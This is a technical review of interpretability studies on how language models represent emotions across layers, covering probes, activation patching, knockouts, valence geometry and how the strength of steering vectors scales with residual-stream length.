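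This interpretation also conflicts with the paper's definition of success, which counts a patch as successful if the model's prediction shifts towards the emotion of the source text. By that definition, patching rage into a grief vignette succeeded because the answer moved towards rage. The patch would then have carried the specific emotion, which is the opposite of Keeman's conclusion. A list of the model's answers would show whether it did.

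In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the best layer for the patch was 26 of 32, late enough that the last token's vector may already contain most of the answer. Replacing that vector could therefore replace the answer, whatever the vignette was about. The experiment still shows that a model can use a vector from a text with emotion words while it processes a text without them.

In the last experiment, Keeman set the output of one layer's attention or feed-forward part to zero. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, removing the attention output at layer 9 cut accuracy by 52.5% on texts with emotion words and by 91.7% on the vignettes. Tak and colleagues had found that the last token first attends to the emotionally important words at layer 9 of this model. Removing any one of 12 or 13 attention outputs (the paper gives both numbers) cut accuracy on the vignettes by more than 20%, but only one attention output had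 that large an effect on the texts with emotion words. An emotion word seems to make the answer more robust to these removals, while a described situation seems to require contributions from many layers. In Gemma-2-9B-it, no single removal had such a large effect on either kind of text.

### Emotion vectors on ordinary text

Hollowell found that much of the geometry of Gemma 2 27B's 171 emotion vectors already exists in the embeddings, before any layer has combined words. In the embeddings, the main axis correlates at 0.48 with human ratings of valence, compared with 0.72 at layer 31. Arousal depends much more on the layers, and its correlation rises from 0.18 to 0.67.

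By layer 31, the vectors do not behave like simple word detectors. When a document contained a vector's own emotion word, the vector peaked on that word only 6.1% of the time. The word could still have contributed to a peak elsewhere, since attention may have copied its content to a later token. At least 52% of the vectors peaked on tokens that carry no concept of their own, so the location of a peak is a poor guide to what caused it.

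### The same words in a different context

In a more controlled study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote prompts that differ in one place and compared, token by token, how strongly each layer's activations pointed along an emotion vector. They describe the depths only as early, middle and late.

In one prompt, a user who has been married for ten years writes that things have been really "hard" or really "good" lately. Both versions then continue identically, saying that the couple is throwing a big anniversary party with close friends and live music and asking what to do. At the word "hard" or "good", the score for "happy" differs most between versions in the early layers. On the words about the party, it differs in the late layers but hardly at all in the early ones. This late-layer gap peaks at "throwing", persists at a low level through the rest of the shared text, and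 becomes large again at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply.

The party words are the same in both versions, so any difference at those tokens must have come through attention from "hard" or "good", or from a token that had already received it. The late layers therefore contain information about the couple's situation that the party words alone could not supply. A probe on the early layers at those tokens would miss this information and score the two descriptions of the party as equally happy.

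The next test changes a single digit in a user's message. The user says they feel really great, have just taken 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol, have no more pain and want help getting more. The larger dose is life-threatening. The early layers show no clear difference at the digit, as one would expect, since neither digit is frightening on its own. In later layers, the score for "terrified" is higher for the larger dose, and the difference peaks sharply at the colon before the reply.

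The user's words are cheerful in both versions, so neither emotion words nor what the user claims to feel can explain this difference. The model has to combine the number with the unit and the name of the drug to arrive at "terrified". Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the score on the user's words as the model's assessment of the situation, and the score at the colon as preparation for a reply that expresses concern.

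Another test uses 16 scenarios, each of which gives two people different emotions and then mentions both people again. At the emotion words, the matching vectors are active from the early layers onwards. At a later mention, such as "her" for a friend who was calm, the score for "calm" is low in the early layers and rises in later ones. The score for the other person's emotion stays low throughout.

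The word "her" has no emotional meaning and could refer to almost anyone. The model must first identify the person and then retrieve her emotion, which takes several layers. Someone who looked only at the early layers would conclude that the model had lost the information about the friend's emotion, although it was still available from the earlier tokens.

### Opposite readings of one sentence

Negation makes the effect of depth especially clear. Sofroniew and colleagues compared users who write that they are feeling an emotion (as in "I am feeling afraid right now") with users who write that they are not ("I am not feeling afraid right now"). The scores below are invented, but they follow the pattern the researchers found.

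| Token | Depth | Fear score, "feeling afraid" | Fear score, "not feeling afraid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "afraid" | Early | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| "afraid" | Late | 6.0 | 0.3 |
| "now" | Early | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Colon before the reply | Early | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Colon before the reply | Late | 4.0 | 0.4 |

At the word "afraid", the early layers give both sentences the same high score because the word is the same. By the late layers, the score is still high in the first sentence but has dropped almost to zero in the second. A researcher who probed the second sentence at this token would report that the user is afraid if they used an early layer, and that the user is not afraid if they used a late one.

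The second sentence differs only in containing "not", so the gap of 5.7 must come from that word. Attention can carry information from "not" to "afraid" directly or through "feeling". Layers only add to the residual stream, so they can't delete the fear that came with "afraid". If the fear vector pointed in the same direction at both depths, the layers in between would have to add −4.7 along it in the second sentence and +1.0 in the first. But each layer has its own fear vector, so part of the drop in the second sentence could come from the change of direction. The gap between the sentences would still require information from "not".

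Whether the early layers reflect negation depends on the token. They do not reflect it at the emotion word, but two tokens later, at "now", they already separate the two sentences. At the colon, the early layers contain little emotion information of any kind, and the difference between the sentences appears only in later layers.

Word order also matters. In "Afraid? Not me", the negation comes after the emotion word. Even the deepest layer at "Afraid" could not reflect it, because a token cannot attend to later tokens. The negation's effect could appear only at "Not" or later.

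### From the current phrase to the coming reply

From these tests, Sofroniew and colleagues describe a progression across layers. The earliest layers encode the emotional connotation of individual words. Early-middle layers contain what they call "sensory" representations, which reflect the emotion of the current phrase in context. Middle-late layers contain "action" representations, which reflect the emotion of the phrase the model expects next.

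The best evidence for the "action" side comes from the colon before the reply. The researchers wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion should differ from that of a sensible answer, such as one from a user who plans to drive through the night after more than 24 hours without sleep. They let Claude write a 20-token reply and measured the emotion vectors on those tokens. The scores on the reply correlated at 0.87 with the scores at the colon, compared with 0.59 for the scores at the end of the user's message. In all eight prompts, the "loving" vector became substantially more active at the colon.

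A comparison with the base model provides similar evidence. Training Claude to be an assistant changed the emotion scores at this colon more in later layers than in early ones. That makes sense if later layers reflect the tone of the planned reply, which such training is meant to shape. However, small changes in many layers add up in the residual stream, so the difference might grow with depth even if no layer were specialised for planning.

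The Tylenol prompt fits the progression less neatly. As the model reads the user's message, the late layers indicate terror even though the next words are a cheerful request for more pills, so these layers are not simply encoding the emotion of the next phrase. The model may already be computing what it will need for its reply, which comes soon afterwards. "Sensory" and "action" are best understood as names for a tendency across depth, since the tests use few prompts and do not identify the exact layers where the change occurs.

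It is also unclear how far the order extends to other models. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) found that valence in Gemma-4-E4B-it is strong in the early layers and collapses towards the later ones.

Both kinds of representation are local, meaning they track the emotion relevant at the current point in the text rather than how a character feels throughout a conversation. In one exchange, an excited user greets Claude with a string of exclamations. The "calm" vector is essentially inactive on the user's message and becomes active on Claude's measured reply. Claude also uses nearly perpendicular directions for the current speaker's emotion and the other party's emotion. Neither direction is specific to the user or the assistant, so they switch people when the turn changes.

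The probe trained on hidden and unexpressed emotions, described earlier, was meant to find a lasting emotional state, but it failed to generalise to ordinary documents. Sofroniew and colleagues do not rule out that such a state exists. It could have a form that a linear probe misses, or be implicit in the keys and values, the stored vectors that attention uses to find and retrieve information from earlier tokens. An assistant that sounds worried for a whole conversation may therefore be retrieving the reasons for worry again at each new token, without any single vector storing the worry between tokens.

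## The layers whose emotion signal affects the answer

A probe can detect information that doesn't affect what the model writes, because the probe is trained without regard to how later layers use that information.

This gap can be wide in speech models. *Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) compared four language models that accept audio on recordings of speakers saying the same or nearly the same words in different ways. One model, DeSTA2.5-Audio, had to decide whether each speaker was asking a question or making a statement. A linear probe on a late layer separated the two perfectly, but the model answered "statement" for every recording unless the prompt described the intonation in words.

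The gap was smaller for emotion. On one set of recordings, Audio-Flamingo-3 named emotions more accurately from the audio than from a transcript, but the improvement was only 43% of that from a written description of the emotion. Yet the logit lens at layer 25 of 28 distinguished the four emotions with an AUROC of 0.84.

In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, the text model Gemma-2-9B-it had to pick 1, 2 or 3 and scored that many points. In some prompts, picking 3 would cause pain, and in others, picking 2 would bring pleasure. The last token's vector separated pain prompts from pleasure prompts almost from the first layer. But when the researchers replaced that vector at layer 15 with the average vector from either the pain prompts or the pleasure prompts, the logit of "2" minus the logit of "3" stayed at 1.25.

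The warning does affect this model, which almost never picked 3 after reading it, so the information probably reaches the answer by another route. The word "pain" was still intact at its own position, and the 26 layers above layer 15, which the study did not examine, could attend to it.

### What a patch and a knockout can show

Activation patching, which copies a vector from one run into another, tests whether that vector is sufficient to change the answer. If the answer does not change, *PatchLens* (2026) concludes that the relevant information was somewhere else. A knockout replaces a vector with zeros or noise to test whether the vector is necessary.

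Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that neither result implies the other. Suppose two attention outputs can each carry to the last token the information that a description is sad, and either one is enough. Removing one doesn't change the answer, although the model uses both. If the answer instead requires both, copying only one from a sad description doesn't change it. A layer that has no effect in one test may therefore matter in the other.

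Knockouts that substitute a vector of zeros can do damage unrelated to emotion, because zero is not a neutral value for a network. Other components may also partly compensate for the missing one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which other components made up for about 70% of the loss.

### Copying an emotion into another description

In each of ten models, Tak and colleagues patched between pairs of event descriptions that the model had labelled with different emotions. Their collection includes "A housemate came at me with a knife" (fear) and "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler" (pride). If the first is the source and the second is the target, a patch copies the last token's vectors at the chosen layers from the first run into the second. It succeeds only if "fear" then gets the highest logit of the 13 emotion words. They counted a change to any other emotion, even a similar one,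 as a failure. They patched five consecutive layers at a time because shorter windows were less effective in larger models.

In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, copying the residual stream had no effect in the early layers. It transferred the emotion in most cases from about layer 10 and kept working up to the last layer. Copying only the attention outputs worked only around layers 9 to 11, and copying only the feed-forward outputs worked in slightly later layers. The other nine models showed the same pattern, with the attention and feed-forward outputs mattering mainly in the middle layers.

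The exact layer numbers depend on the window. When a patch replaces the last token's residual stream at five consecutive layers, only the final replacement matters, because it overwrites the effects of the other four. Each window is labelled by its middle layer, so a residual patch "at layer 10" in effect sets the vector after layer 12. The transition could therefore be up to two layers later than the labelled layer.

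With attention or feed-forward outputs, all five replacements affect the result, which can exaggerate a peak. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that patching several feed-forward outputs together gave a more pronounced peak than adding up the effects of single layers. Tak and colleagues checked for this in Llama 3.2 1B by patching attention outputs in windows of one, three and five layers. Success rates rose with window size, but layer 10 remained the peak even when they patched one layer at a time.

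### Why late patches succeed

A simplified model shows why residual patches keep working in the late layers while attention patches stop working. The score is the logit of "fear" minus the logit of "pride". In the knife run, attention adds 1, 2 and 1 to the score at layers 9, 10 and 11, for a total of 4. In the cobbler run, it subtracts the same amounts, for a total of −4. No other layer changes the score, and we assume a patch does not alter what later layers add. The table gives the final score of the cobbler run after each patch.

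| Patched layer | Residual stream copied | Attention output copied |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −4 | −4 |
| 9 | −2 | −2 |
| 10 | +2 | 0 |
| 11 | +4 | −2 |
| 9 to 11 together | +4 | +4 |
| 14 | +4 | −4 |
| 16 | +4 | −4 |

A residual patch at layer 5 fails because the cobbler description still adds its own −4 later. At layer 14, the copied vector already contains everything that attention added at layers 9 to 11, so the answer becomes "fear" even though layer 14 itself contributed nothing. A patch at layer 16 is certain to succeed because the unembedding uses only the last token's final vector, which the patch copies.

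Residual patches at late layers would therefore work for any kind of information, wherever the model had computed it. The useful evidence is the layer where residual patches start to work and the narrow range of layers where attention patches work.

This also weakens the patching results for the speech models. Peng and Nuchged replaced the last token's vector with one from a recording of the opposite emotion, and all 16 average shifts went in the predicted direction. But they patched at layers 25 to 32, in models with 28 or 32 layers. A patch that late mostly copies over the other recording's answer, so the result adds little to the logit lens results at those layers. The late patch in *Whether, Not Which* has the same weakness.

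The table also shows that counting only changed answers can miss partial effects. Copying the attention output at layer 9 or layer 11 alone moves the score by 2, half the change needed for a tie, but a success rate would show no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend measuring the difference between logits for this reason. Layers outside 9 to 11 may also contribute to the emotion label without affecting the success rates Tak and colleagues report.

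Patching the last token fails in early layers because the emotional content is still at the words of the description, so these failures don't show that the early layers are idle. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) traced a similar movement of information between tokens in OLMo-2-13B, using sentences in which a linguist or an actor sees a student and the model must identify who saw the student. Patching worked at the word "linguist" or "actor" in early layers and at the last token in late layers.

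### Knockouts, attention weights and a control task

Tak and colleagues also replaced outputs at the last token of Llama 3.2 1B with zeros or with random vectors of the same length, and measured how often the model still gave its original answer. Removing layer 10's attention output changed the answer most often, far more often than removing its feed-forward output. Above layer 10, removing a layer's attention output had little effect, even when they removed it at every token. Removing the residual stream changed answers at all depths, as expected, because it deletes all the information accumulated at the last token.

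Knockouts alone could miss the effect of later layers if several of them supplied the same information, but patching attention outputs in those layers did not transfer the emotion either. The two tests are good evidence that, by about layer 10, the last token of this model has collected most of the information needed to name the emotion.

The attention weights only partly fit this account. For every description, the researchers recorded the three tokens that each attention head (each layer has several) weighted most heavily at the last token. Emotional words enter this list at layer 9, just before the critical knockout, which fits the account. But they stay on it until the last few layers, where the last token attends mostly to itself. In the layers just above 10, then, the model still attends to emotional words although its answer no longer depends on doing so. Attention weights, like probes,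 can therefore reveal a connection that doesn't affect the answer.

Tak and colleagues tested whether the middle layers carry whatever information the answer requires. They kept the prompt format but asked for the first word of each description, so the answer for "My dog died last week" was "My". Patching attention outputs now worked best near the final layers, with a less distinct peak, so not every answer has to pass through the middle layers.

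However, the control does not show that these layers are specific to emotion, because finding the first word requires copying a token, while naming an emotion requires classifying a situation. Asking whether the event happened at home or at work would be a closer comparison. If the same middle layers mattered there too, their role would be to gather evidence for judgements about a text in general.

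### Good news late, bad news early?

Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, used patching to argue that models process good and bad news at different depths. The experiments covered Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and two small Qwen2.5 models, with 100 pairs of prompts for each kind of news. In one example, the user has just been accepted into or rejected from a dream PhD program. The neutral baseline for both versions is that the user has just received an email about the program.

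Venkatesh scored the first token of the reply as the average log-probability of ten positive words, such as "congratulations" and "thrilled", minus the average for six negative ones. For each layer, the study copied the residual stream from the good-news or bad-news run into the baseline run and recorded the change in score. The layer with the largest change was the peak for that prompt. The typical peak was at 53 to 66% of the model's depth for good news and 14 to 27% for bad news, a highly significant difference in all three models.

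Venkatesh suggests that words such as "rejected" are distinctive enough for the early layers to detect, while a warm reply requires more context. If this is right, the model does not represent good and bad news as two ends of one scale, and an early layer would be a natural place to monitor for negative reactions.

Before patching, Venkatesh checked that the replies distinguish the two kinds of news. A pair passes this "flip test" if good news raises the score above the baseline and bad news about the same situation lowers it.

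| Model | Layers | Good news raises the score | Bad news lowers it | Both, if independent | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 79% | 88% | 70% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 92% | 86% | 79% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 89% | 95% | 85% | 85% |

Venkatesh compares the flip rates with a chance level of 50%, but two independent coin tosses would produce the required pair of signs only 25% of the time. A model that responded only to the topic would score the same for both kinds of news, so it would almost never pass. The replies clearly depend on whether the news is good or bad. Still, the flip rates are almost exactly what the two separate success rates predict, so the test adds little information beyond those rates. A model that only recognised the words "accepted" and "rejected" could also pass. The test involves no patching, so it provides no evidence about layers.

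### Which tokens were patched

The result depends on which tokens received the copied vectors, which the main description of the method does not specify. If the patch replaced the vectors at every token, all later layers would compute exactly what they had computed in the good-news run. Patching any layer would therefore give the same final score, and the choice of a "peak" would be arbitrary.

The published correlations make it very unlikely that every token was replaced. If they all had been, the largest patch effect for a good-news prompt would have equaled the full difference in score between that prompt and its baseline, so the two numbers would have correlated perfectly. Venkatesh reports correlations of only 0.11 to 0.37.

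Patching only the last token does not fit well either. Near the top of the model, it should restore most of the good-news score, as it restored the emotion label for Tak and colleagues, and this would usually produce a strong correlation too. The paper's heatmaps use a third procedure, patching one token at one layer at a time, and the largest effects tend to lie around the phrase that gives the outcome. If the peaks came from a similar sweep, a peak could fall at a low layer because the patch had simply inserted the word "rejected" before the model had processed it. The paper does not explain how it would have combined the results for each token into one number per layer.

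### How a signed maximum could create early peaks

The paper defines the peak as the layer with the "maximum" patch effect, without specifying whether this means the largest signed value or the largest absolute value. Bad news should lower the score, so its strongest effects should be negative. Suppose that bad-news patches at layers 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14 change the score by +0.1, 0, −1.5, −3.0 and −2.5 (invented numbers). The largest absolute effect is at layer 11, but the largest signed value is at layer 2, where the patch barely changes the score.

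Now suppose that good news has effects of the same size but opposite sign above layer 5, with +3.0 at layer 11. Both definitions place its peak at layer 11. A signed maximum would therefore produce late peaks for good news and early peaks for bad news, the pattern Venkatesh found, even if the model processed both in the same layers.

Other results in the paper give conflicting evidence about whether it used absolute values. For bad news, larger patch effects went with lower scores (correlations of −0.49 to −0.68), as expected if it had. But absolute values should also have given a clear positive correlation for good news. The heatmaps use a signed colour scale on which larger positive effects are brighter, so a patch with no effect looks brighter than one that correctly lowers the score.

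The steering experiment also doesn't support an early site for bad news. Venkatesh built a vector from the good-news prompts at their typical peak layer and added it to 50 neutral prompts. It raised the score for 92 to 100% of them, depending on the model. The bad-news vector, taken from and added at the early layer, had the opposite of the intended effect in Llama and only a weak effect in the Qwen models. This result would be explained if the early layer's emotion signal doesn't affect the answer, though adding a vector early can fail for other reasons.

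Zhang and Nanda describe a remedy, dividing each patch effect by the difference between the two unpatched scores. In the example, the difference for bad news might be −3.0, so the effect at layer 11 would become −3.0 / −3.0 = 1, and the effect at layer 2 would be about −0.03. A positive value then always means that the patch moved the score in the expected direction, and the maximum means the same thing for both kinds of news.

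### The word lists and the prompts

Of the six negative words ("okay", "noted", "fine", "ordinary", "received" and "sorry"), only "sorry" is clearly negative. The score therefore mostly measures whether a reply is enthusiastic or flat. The first token of a reply that begins "I'm sorry to hear that" is "I", which is in neither list. *Do LLMs Actually Feel Happy For You?*, an earlier account of the project with 50 pairs per condition and two models, acknowledges that the score may suit one kind of news better than the other.

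Venkatesh repeated the scoring with two other pairs of word lists, whose negative words included "unfortunately" and "rejected". Good news still raised the average score and bad news still lowered it in every model. Scores from the different lists put the prompts in a broadly similar order, with correlations of 0.47 to 0.87. This is good evidence that the models' replies differ as described. But the check covered only the scores of whole runs, so the peak layers could still change with the word list.

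The difference in depth also held within academia and personal life in every model. It was weaker in the third subject area, careers, and was not significant there at the 5% level in the larger Qwen model. One career baseline, "My contract renewal came through this week", is good news, so some of the weakness may come from the prompts.

Some sentence pairs also differ in more than valence. One heatmap compares bad news about regaining lost weight with a neutral sentence about a hiking trail, so copying early vectors between them changes the topic as well as the mood. Consistent results across models and subjects cannot correct for such mismatches, or for a signed maximum, because both would affect every comparison in the same way.

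The finding that bad news acts earlier than good news is not yet confirmed. Rerunning the patches with named token positions, divided effects and better-matched sentences would settle most of the doubt, and would take little compute because the models are small.

### What patching adds to a probe

In Llama 3.2 1B, the curves for residual patching and probing both rise until about layer 10 and then stay high. From about layer 10 onwards, copying the last token's vector usually changes the label, which shows that the answer depends on the emotion signal in that vector. The probe results alone could not show this. Patching and removing the separate outputs shows that attention in layers 9 to 11 supplies the signal. The probes Tak and colleagues trained on attention outputs gave more scattered results.

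These results concern a model that picks one emotion word out of 13. In a longer reply, every new token can attend to the description again, and the model must also choose a subject and tone and write grammatical sentences. The layers that determine the label at the end of a prompt may not be the ones that most affect the emotional tone of several paragraphs.

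## What counts as the same emotion vector at another layer

If a researcher adds a fear vector at layer 10, then at layer 20, and the second text is less fearful, layer 20 may be a worse place to add fear. Alternatively, the vector's direction may no longer represent fear at layer 20, or the vector may be too small relative to the residual stream, which has a larger norm there. Which explanations are possible depends on what the researcher kept the same at both layers.

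The simplest option is to add the same vector at every layer. Another is to extract a fresh fear vector at each layer and add it at its natural length. A third is to rescale the fresh vectors to equal relative strength, so that each vector's length is the same fraction of the residual stream's length at its layer. The invented example below assumes a stream of length 25 at layer 10 and 100 at layer 20.

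| Comparison | Added at layer 10 | Added at layer 20 | Relative strength at layers 10 and 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector | (3, 4) | (3, 4) | 20% and 5% |
| Fresh vectors, natural length | (3, 4) | (0, 10) | 20% and 10% |
| Fresh vectors, equal relative strength | (3, 4) | (0, 20) | 20% and 20% |

With the fixed vector, a weak result at layer 20 could have any of the three causes. Using a fresh vector for each layer corrects for differences in direction, but at its natural length, the vector added at layer 20 is still half as large relative to the residual stream. Scaling the vectors to equal relative strength corrects for that too, assuming that equal fractions of the stream are a fair comparison.

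Adding the same vector at two different layers is useful for measuring what the layers between them contribute. A vector added at layer 10 stays in the running total, so adding it at layer 20 instead leaves out only what layers 11 to 20 would have computed from it. Any difference between the two outputs comes from that computation.

### Valence as the main axis

How much the direction changes with depth is partly known for valence. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, extracted vectors for the same 171 emotions as the Claude study at nearly every layer of two open models, Gemma-4-E4B (42 layers) and Apertus-8B (32 layers). Each model wrote one set of stories, and both models read both sets. At each layer, the researchers found the main axis of the emotion vectors (their first principal component) and correlated it with human ratings of valence. These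 are the results for the stories that Gemma wrote:

| Layer | Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| 17 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 21 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| 30 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 40 | 0.18 | no such layer |

In Gemma the correlation peaks at layer 16 and collapses at layer 17. In Apertus it stays low until past the middle of the network and then rises steeply. The stories that Apertus wrote give the same two patterns, so Gemma's collapse is not specific to one set of stories.

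It would be easy to conclude that Gemma loses track of valence at layer 17, but the main axis is only the direction along which the emotion vectors differ most. If they start to differ more in some other respect, that becomes the main axis, even if valence is as easy to read as before. In this invented example, the first entry is valence and the second is arousal:

| Emotion | Lower layer | Higher layer |
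|---|---|---|
| Joy | (3, 2) | (3, 4) |
| Serenity | (3, −2) | (3, −4) |
| Terror | (−3, 2) | (−3, 4) |
| Gloom | (−3, −2) | (−3, −4) |

The emotion vectors differ most in valence at the lower layer, so their main axis correlates perfectly with it. At the higher layer they differ most in arousal, and the main axis no longer correlates with valence at all. The valence entries are the same at both layers, however, so a probe that read them at the higher layer would still separate pleasant from unpleasant emotions without error.

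Something similar probably happens in Gemma. Layer 17 adds one update to the stream, so the valence information from layer 16 remains unless that update cancels it. Emotional structure also remains in the later layers, where the second component correlates more strongly with arousal at layer 36 (0.43) than at layer 16 (0.17). A valence probe trained on some emotions and tested on others would show whether the valence information remains too.

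### How the geometry can stay while the direction changes

To compare whole layers, van der Ben and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two layers arrange the emotions. For each layer, they subtracted the mean from the 171 emotion vectors and took the dot product of every pair, which gives a 171 by 171 table. CKA is the cosine between the two layers' tables, each treated as one long list of numbers. It is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if they are orthogonal.

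In the example above, joy's dot products with the four emotions are (13, 5, −5, −13) at the lower layer and (25, −7, 7, −25) at the higher one. The cosine between these rows is

580 / √(388 × 1348) ≈ 0.80

The other three rows contain the same numbers in a different order, so CKA for the two layers is also 0.80. The overall arrangement is similar, although the main axis has switched from valence to arousal.

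Rotation also doesn't affect CKA. Suppose a layer turned every vector in the lower-layer column by 90 degrees, so that joy moved from (3, 2) to (−2, 3). All the dot products would stay the same, so CKA would be exactly 1. But valence would be in the second entry, and the first would hold arousal with its sign reversed. Adding the old valence vector would therefore make the text calmer instead of more pleasant.

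In Gemma-4-E4B, CKA was at least 0.73 between any two layers, including layers on either side of the collapse. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that valence information is preserved, but this is only moderate evidence, because a few large differences between the vectors can dominate CKA. Apertus is an extreme example. From layer 2 to layer 8, its main-axis correlation for the Gemma stories stays between 0.0894 and 0.0895, with CKA close to 1. The main axis in these layers is probably one large component that layer 2 or an earlier layer added and that has little to do with valence.

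The researchers also estimated a valence direction at each layer and compared them across layers. In Gemma-4-E4B, with Gemma's stories, the directions partly agreed within three groups of layers (2 to 8, 9 to 14 and 28 to 40), but the cosine between neighbouring layers reached only about 0.55. In Apertus, with its own stories, no two layers had a cosine above 0.49 in absolute value, and the researchers suspect this is noise.

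Such low values are surprising for neighbouring layers, because the residual stream carries most of its content from one layer to the next. With at most 171 rated emotions and thousands of entries per vector, many directions fit the ratings about equally well, so some of the apparent rotation may be estimation error.

### Stable geometry in Claude, Gemma 2 and Mistral

Sofroniew and colleagues made a similar comparison at 14 evenly spaced layers in the middle of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They computed the cosine between every pair of emotion vectors at each layer, then compared the resulting tables across layers. The structure was fairly stable, especially from the early-middle to the late layers. Like CKA, this method is unaffected by rotation. The result shows that similar emotions stay similar at different depths, but not that a vector from one layer would work at another.

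Even in this stable geometry, the order of the components changed from layer to layer. Arousal appeared in the second component, the third or a mixture of the two. This makes it more plausible that Gemma's valence axis was still present but was no longer the first component.

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, tested the arrangement of emotions without relying on a single main axis. For each pair of emotions in a set of Reddit comments, they trained a probe to tell the two apart and treated its accuracy as the distance between them. They used these distances to draw a two-dimensional map of the emotions at each layer, then rotated and rescaled the map to best fit human ratings of valence and arousal. They shuffled the emotion labels 2,000 times to find out how good a fit could arise by chance.

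The fit was significant at 36 of 42 layers in Gemma-2-9B and 17 of 32 in Mistral-7B, including Mistral's last 14. At a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two significant layers in each model. The lack of a recognisable map in Mistral's early layers is unsurprising, because the probes could barely distinguish emotions there. In Gemma-2-9B, the probes averaged more than 90% accuracy at every layer.

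These numbers are consistent with the collapse in Gemma-4-E4B, because the models are different and a map can match the ratings overall even when its longest axis is not valence. A significant fit can also be weak, so significance at 36 layers does not mean the fit is equally good at all of them.

None of these comparisons tests whether an emotion vector from one layer works at another. Van der Ben and colleagues list this as a question for future work. Until someone tests it for a given model, extracting a new vector at each layer is safer. But calling these vectors "the same emotion" only means that they came from the same texts and extraction method. A vector from an early layer may mostly capture the connotations of words, while one from a later layer may mostly capture the tone of the coming reply.

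### Relative strength

Researchers usually set the size of an injection with one of two formulas:

h′ = h + αv

h′ = h + α‖h‖v̂

Here h is the residual stream vector at one token, v is the emotion vector, and h′ is the result. ‖h‖ is the length of h, and v̂ is v scaled to length 1. In the first formula, α multiplies v at its original length. In the second, α is the relative strength. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses the second formula because a fixed α in the first can be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another.

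The table uses invented numbers for an emotion vector of length 8 at three layers with different stream lengths. The third column shows how far adding the vector turns the stream if the two are perpendicular.

| Length of the stream | Relative strength of a vector of length 8 | Change in the stream's direction | Vector length needed for 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 39° | 2 |
| 40 | 20% | 11° | 8 |
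| 120 | 7% | 4° | 24 |

The change in direction matters because, in most current models, each attention part and feed-forward part first rescales the stream to a standard length, so its output depends mainly on the stream's direction. The same vector of length 8 would change the next layer's input drastically in the first row and hardly at all in the last.

*Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added vectors with fixed coefficients at different layers of Gemma 2 2B and measured accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test. As expected, large coefficients reduced accuracy most in the early layers, where the residual stream has the smallest norm.

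### How fast the residual stream grows

The stream tends to get longer with depth because every layer adds to it, and the same addition changes a long stream less than a short one. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) explain why later layers' outputs don't grow enough to make up for this. Before training, each part of each layer produces an output of about the same length because its input has been rescaled. Training could give later layers larger weights, but most training methods discourage large weights. In Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers found that the stream grew rapidly, while the layers' contributions relative to its length dropped sharply around the middle and rose again only in the last few layers.

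*GEMS* (Deng, 2026) reports the activation's length at every layer of Qwen3.5-4B-Base for one prompt. The length rose from 2.1 at the first layer to 84.7 at the last, about a 40-fold increase. It hardly changed from layer 10 to layer 15 (10.5 to 11.1), then grew almost eightfold over the next 16 layers. A vector of length 2 would have a relative strength of 18% at layer 15 and just over 2% at the last layer.

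The residual stream's length grows at different rates in different models. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) gives increases of 4.3 times in GPT-2 small, 4.4 times in Qwen3-8B-Base and 1.5 times in Gemma-2-2B, over the layers it covers. Growth can still be steep over a few layers of Gemma-2-2B, where *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports a length of about 75 at layer 22 and about 188 at layer 24. Normalised depth alone therefore doesn't predict how strong an added vector will be relative to the stream, so one has to measure the stream's length in the model being steered.

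The measured length also depends on which tokens are included. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found that the first token of a prompt has an unusual length in Llama and Qwen models, so including it can distort an average. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reported that the stream at one layer of a Qwen model had an average length of 1,577 on prompt tokens and about 840 on reply tokens. A vector of length 1,000 is 63% of the first figure and 119% of the second. A researcher who set the strength from the prompt would therefore add almost twice as much as intended, relative to the stream, during the reply. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* avoids this problem by using each token's own length.

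### Equal strength and equal effect

Relative strength cannot fully predict how much a vector will damage the text, because two layers can respond very differently to the same relative strength. *Look Before You Steer* scaled its vectors by the length of the stream, so their relative strength was the same at layers 22 and 24 of Gemma-2-2B, but at layer 24 the text became incoherent. The paper attributes this to the vectors' greater absolute length, about 2.5 times that at layer 22.

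Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four models at seven depths with a relative strength of 20%, using vectors for behaviours such as flattery and refusal, not emotions. Each time, Raj steered one behaviour and measured how much the probability of six others changed. This side effect averaged about 0.036 at a normalised depth of 0.42 and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths. Differences in relative strength cannot explain the peak, because the relative strength was the same at every depth.

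Raj's first scan for the best layer for each behaviour used the same coefficients at every layer. The relative strength therefore varied with depth, which may partly explain the preference for particular layers.

Other researchers measure strength against the emotion vector instead of the stream. Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, extracted a fear vector from images at layers 22 to 24 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images and text. The vector's length was 33 to 59, and the stream's was about 244 to 391. Zhou uses the vector's own length as the unit, so α = 1 adds the average difference between frightening and neutral scenes. Adding a full stream length would be about seven times that difference.

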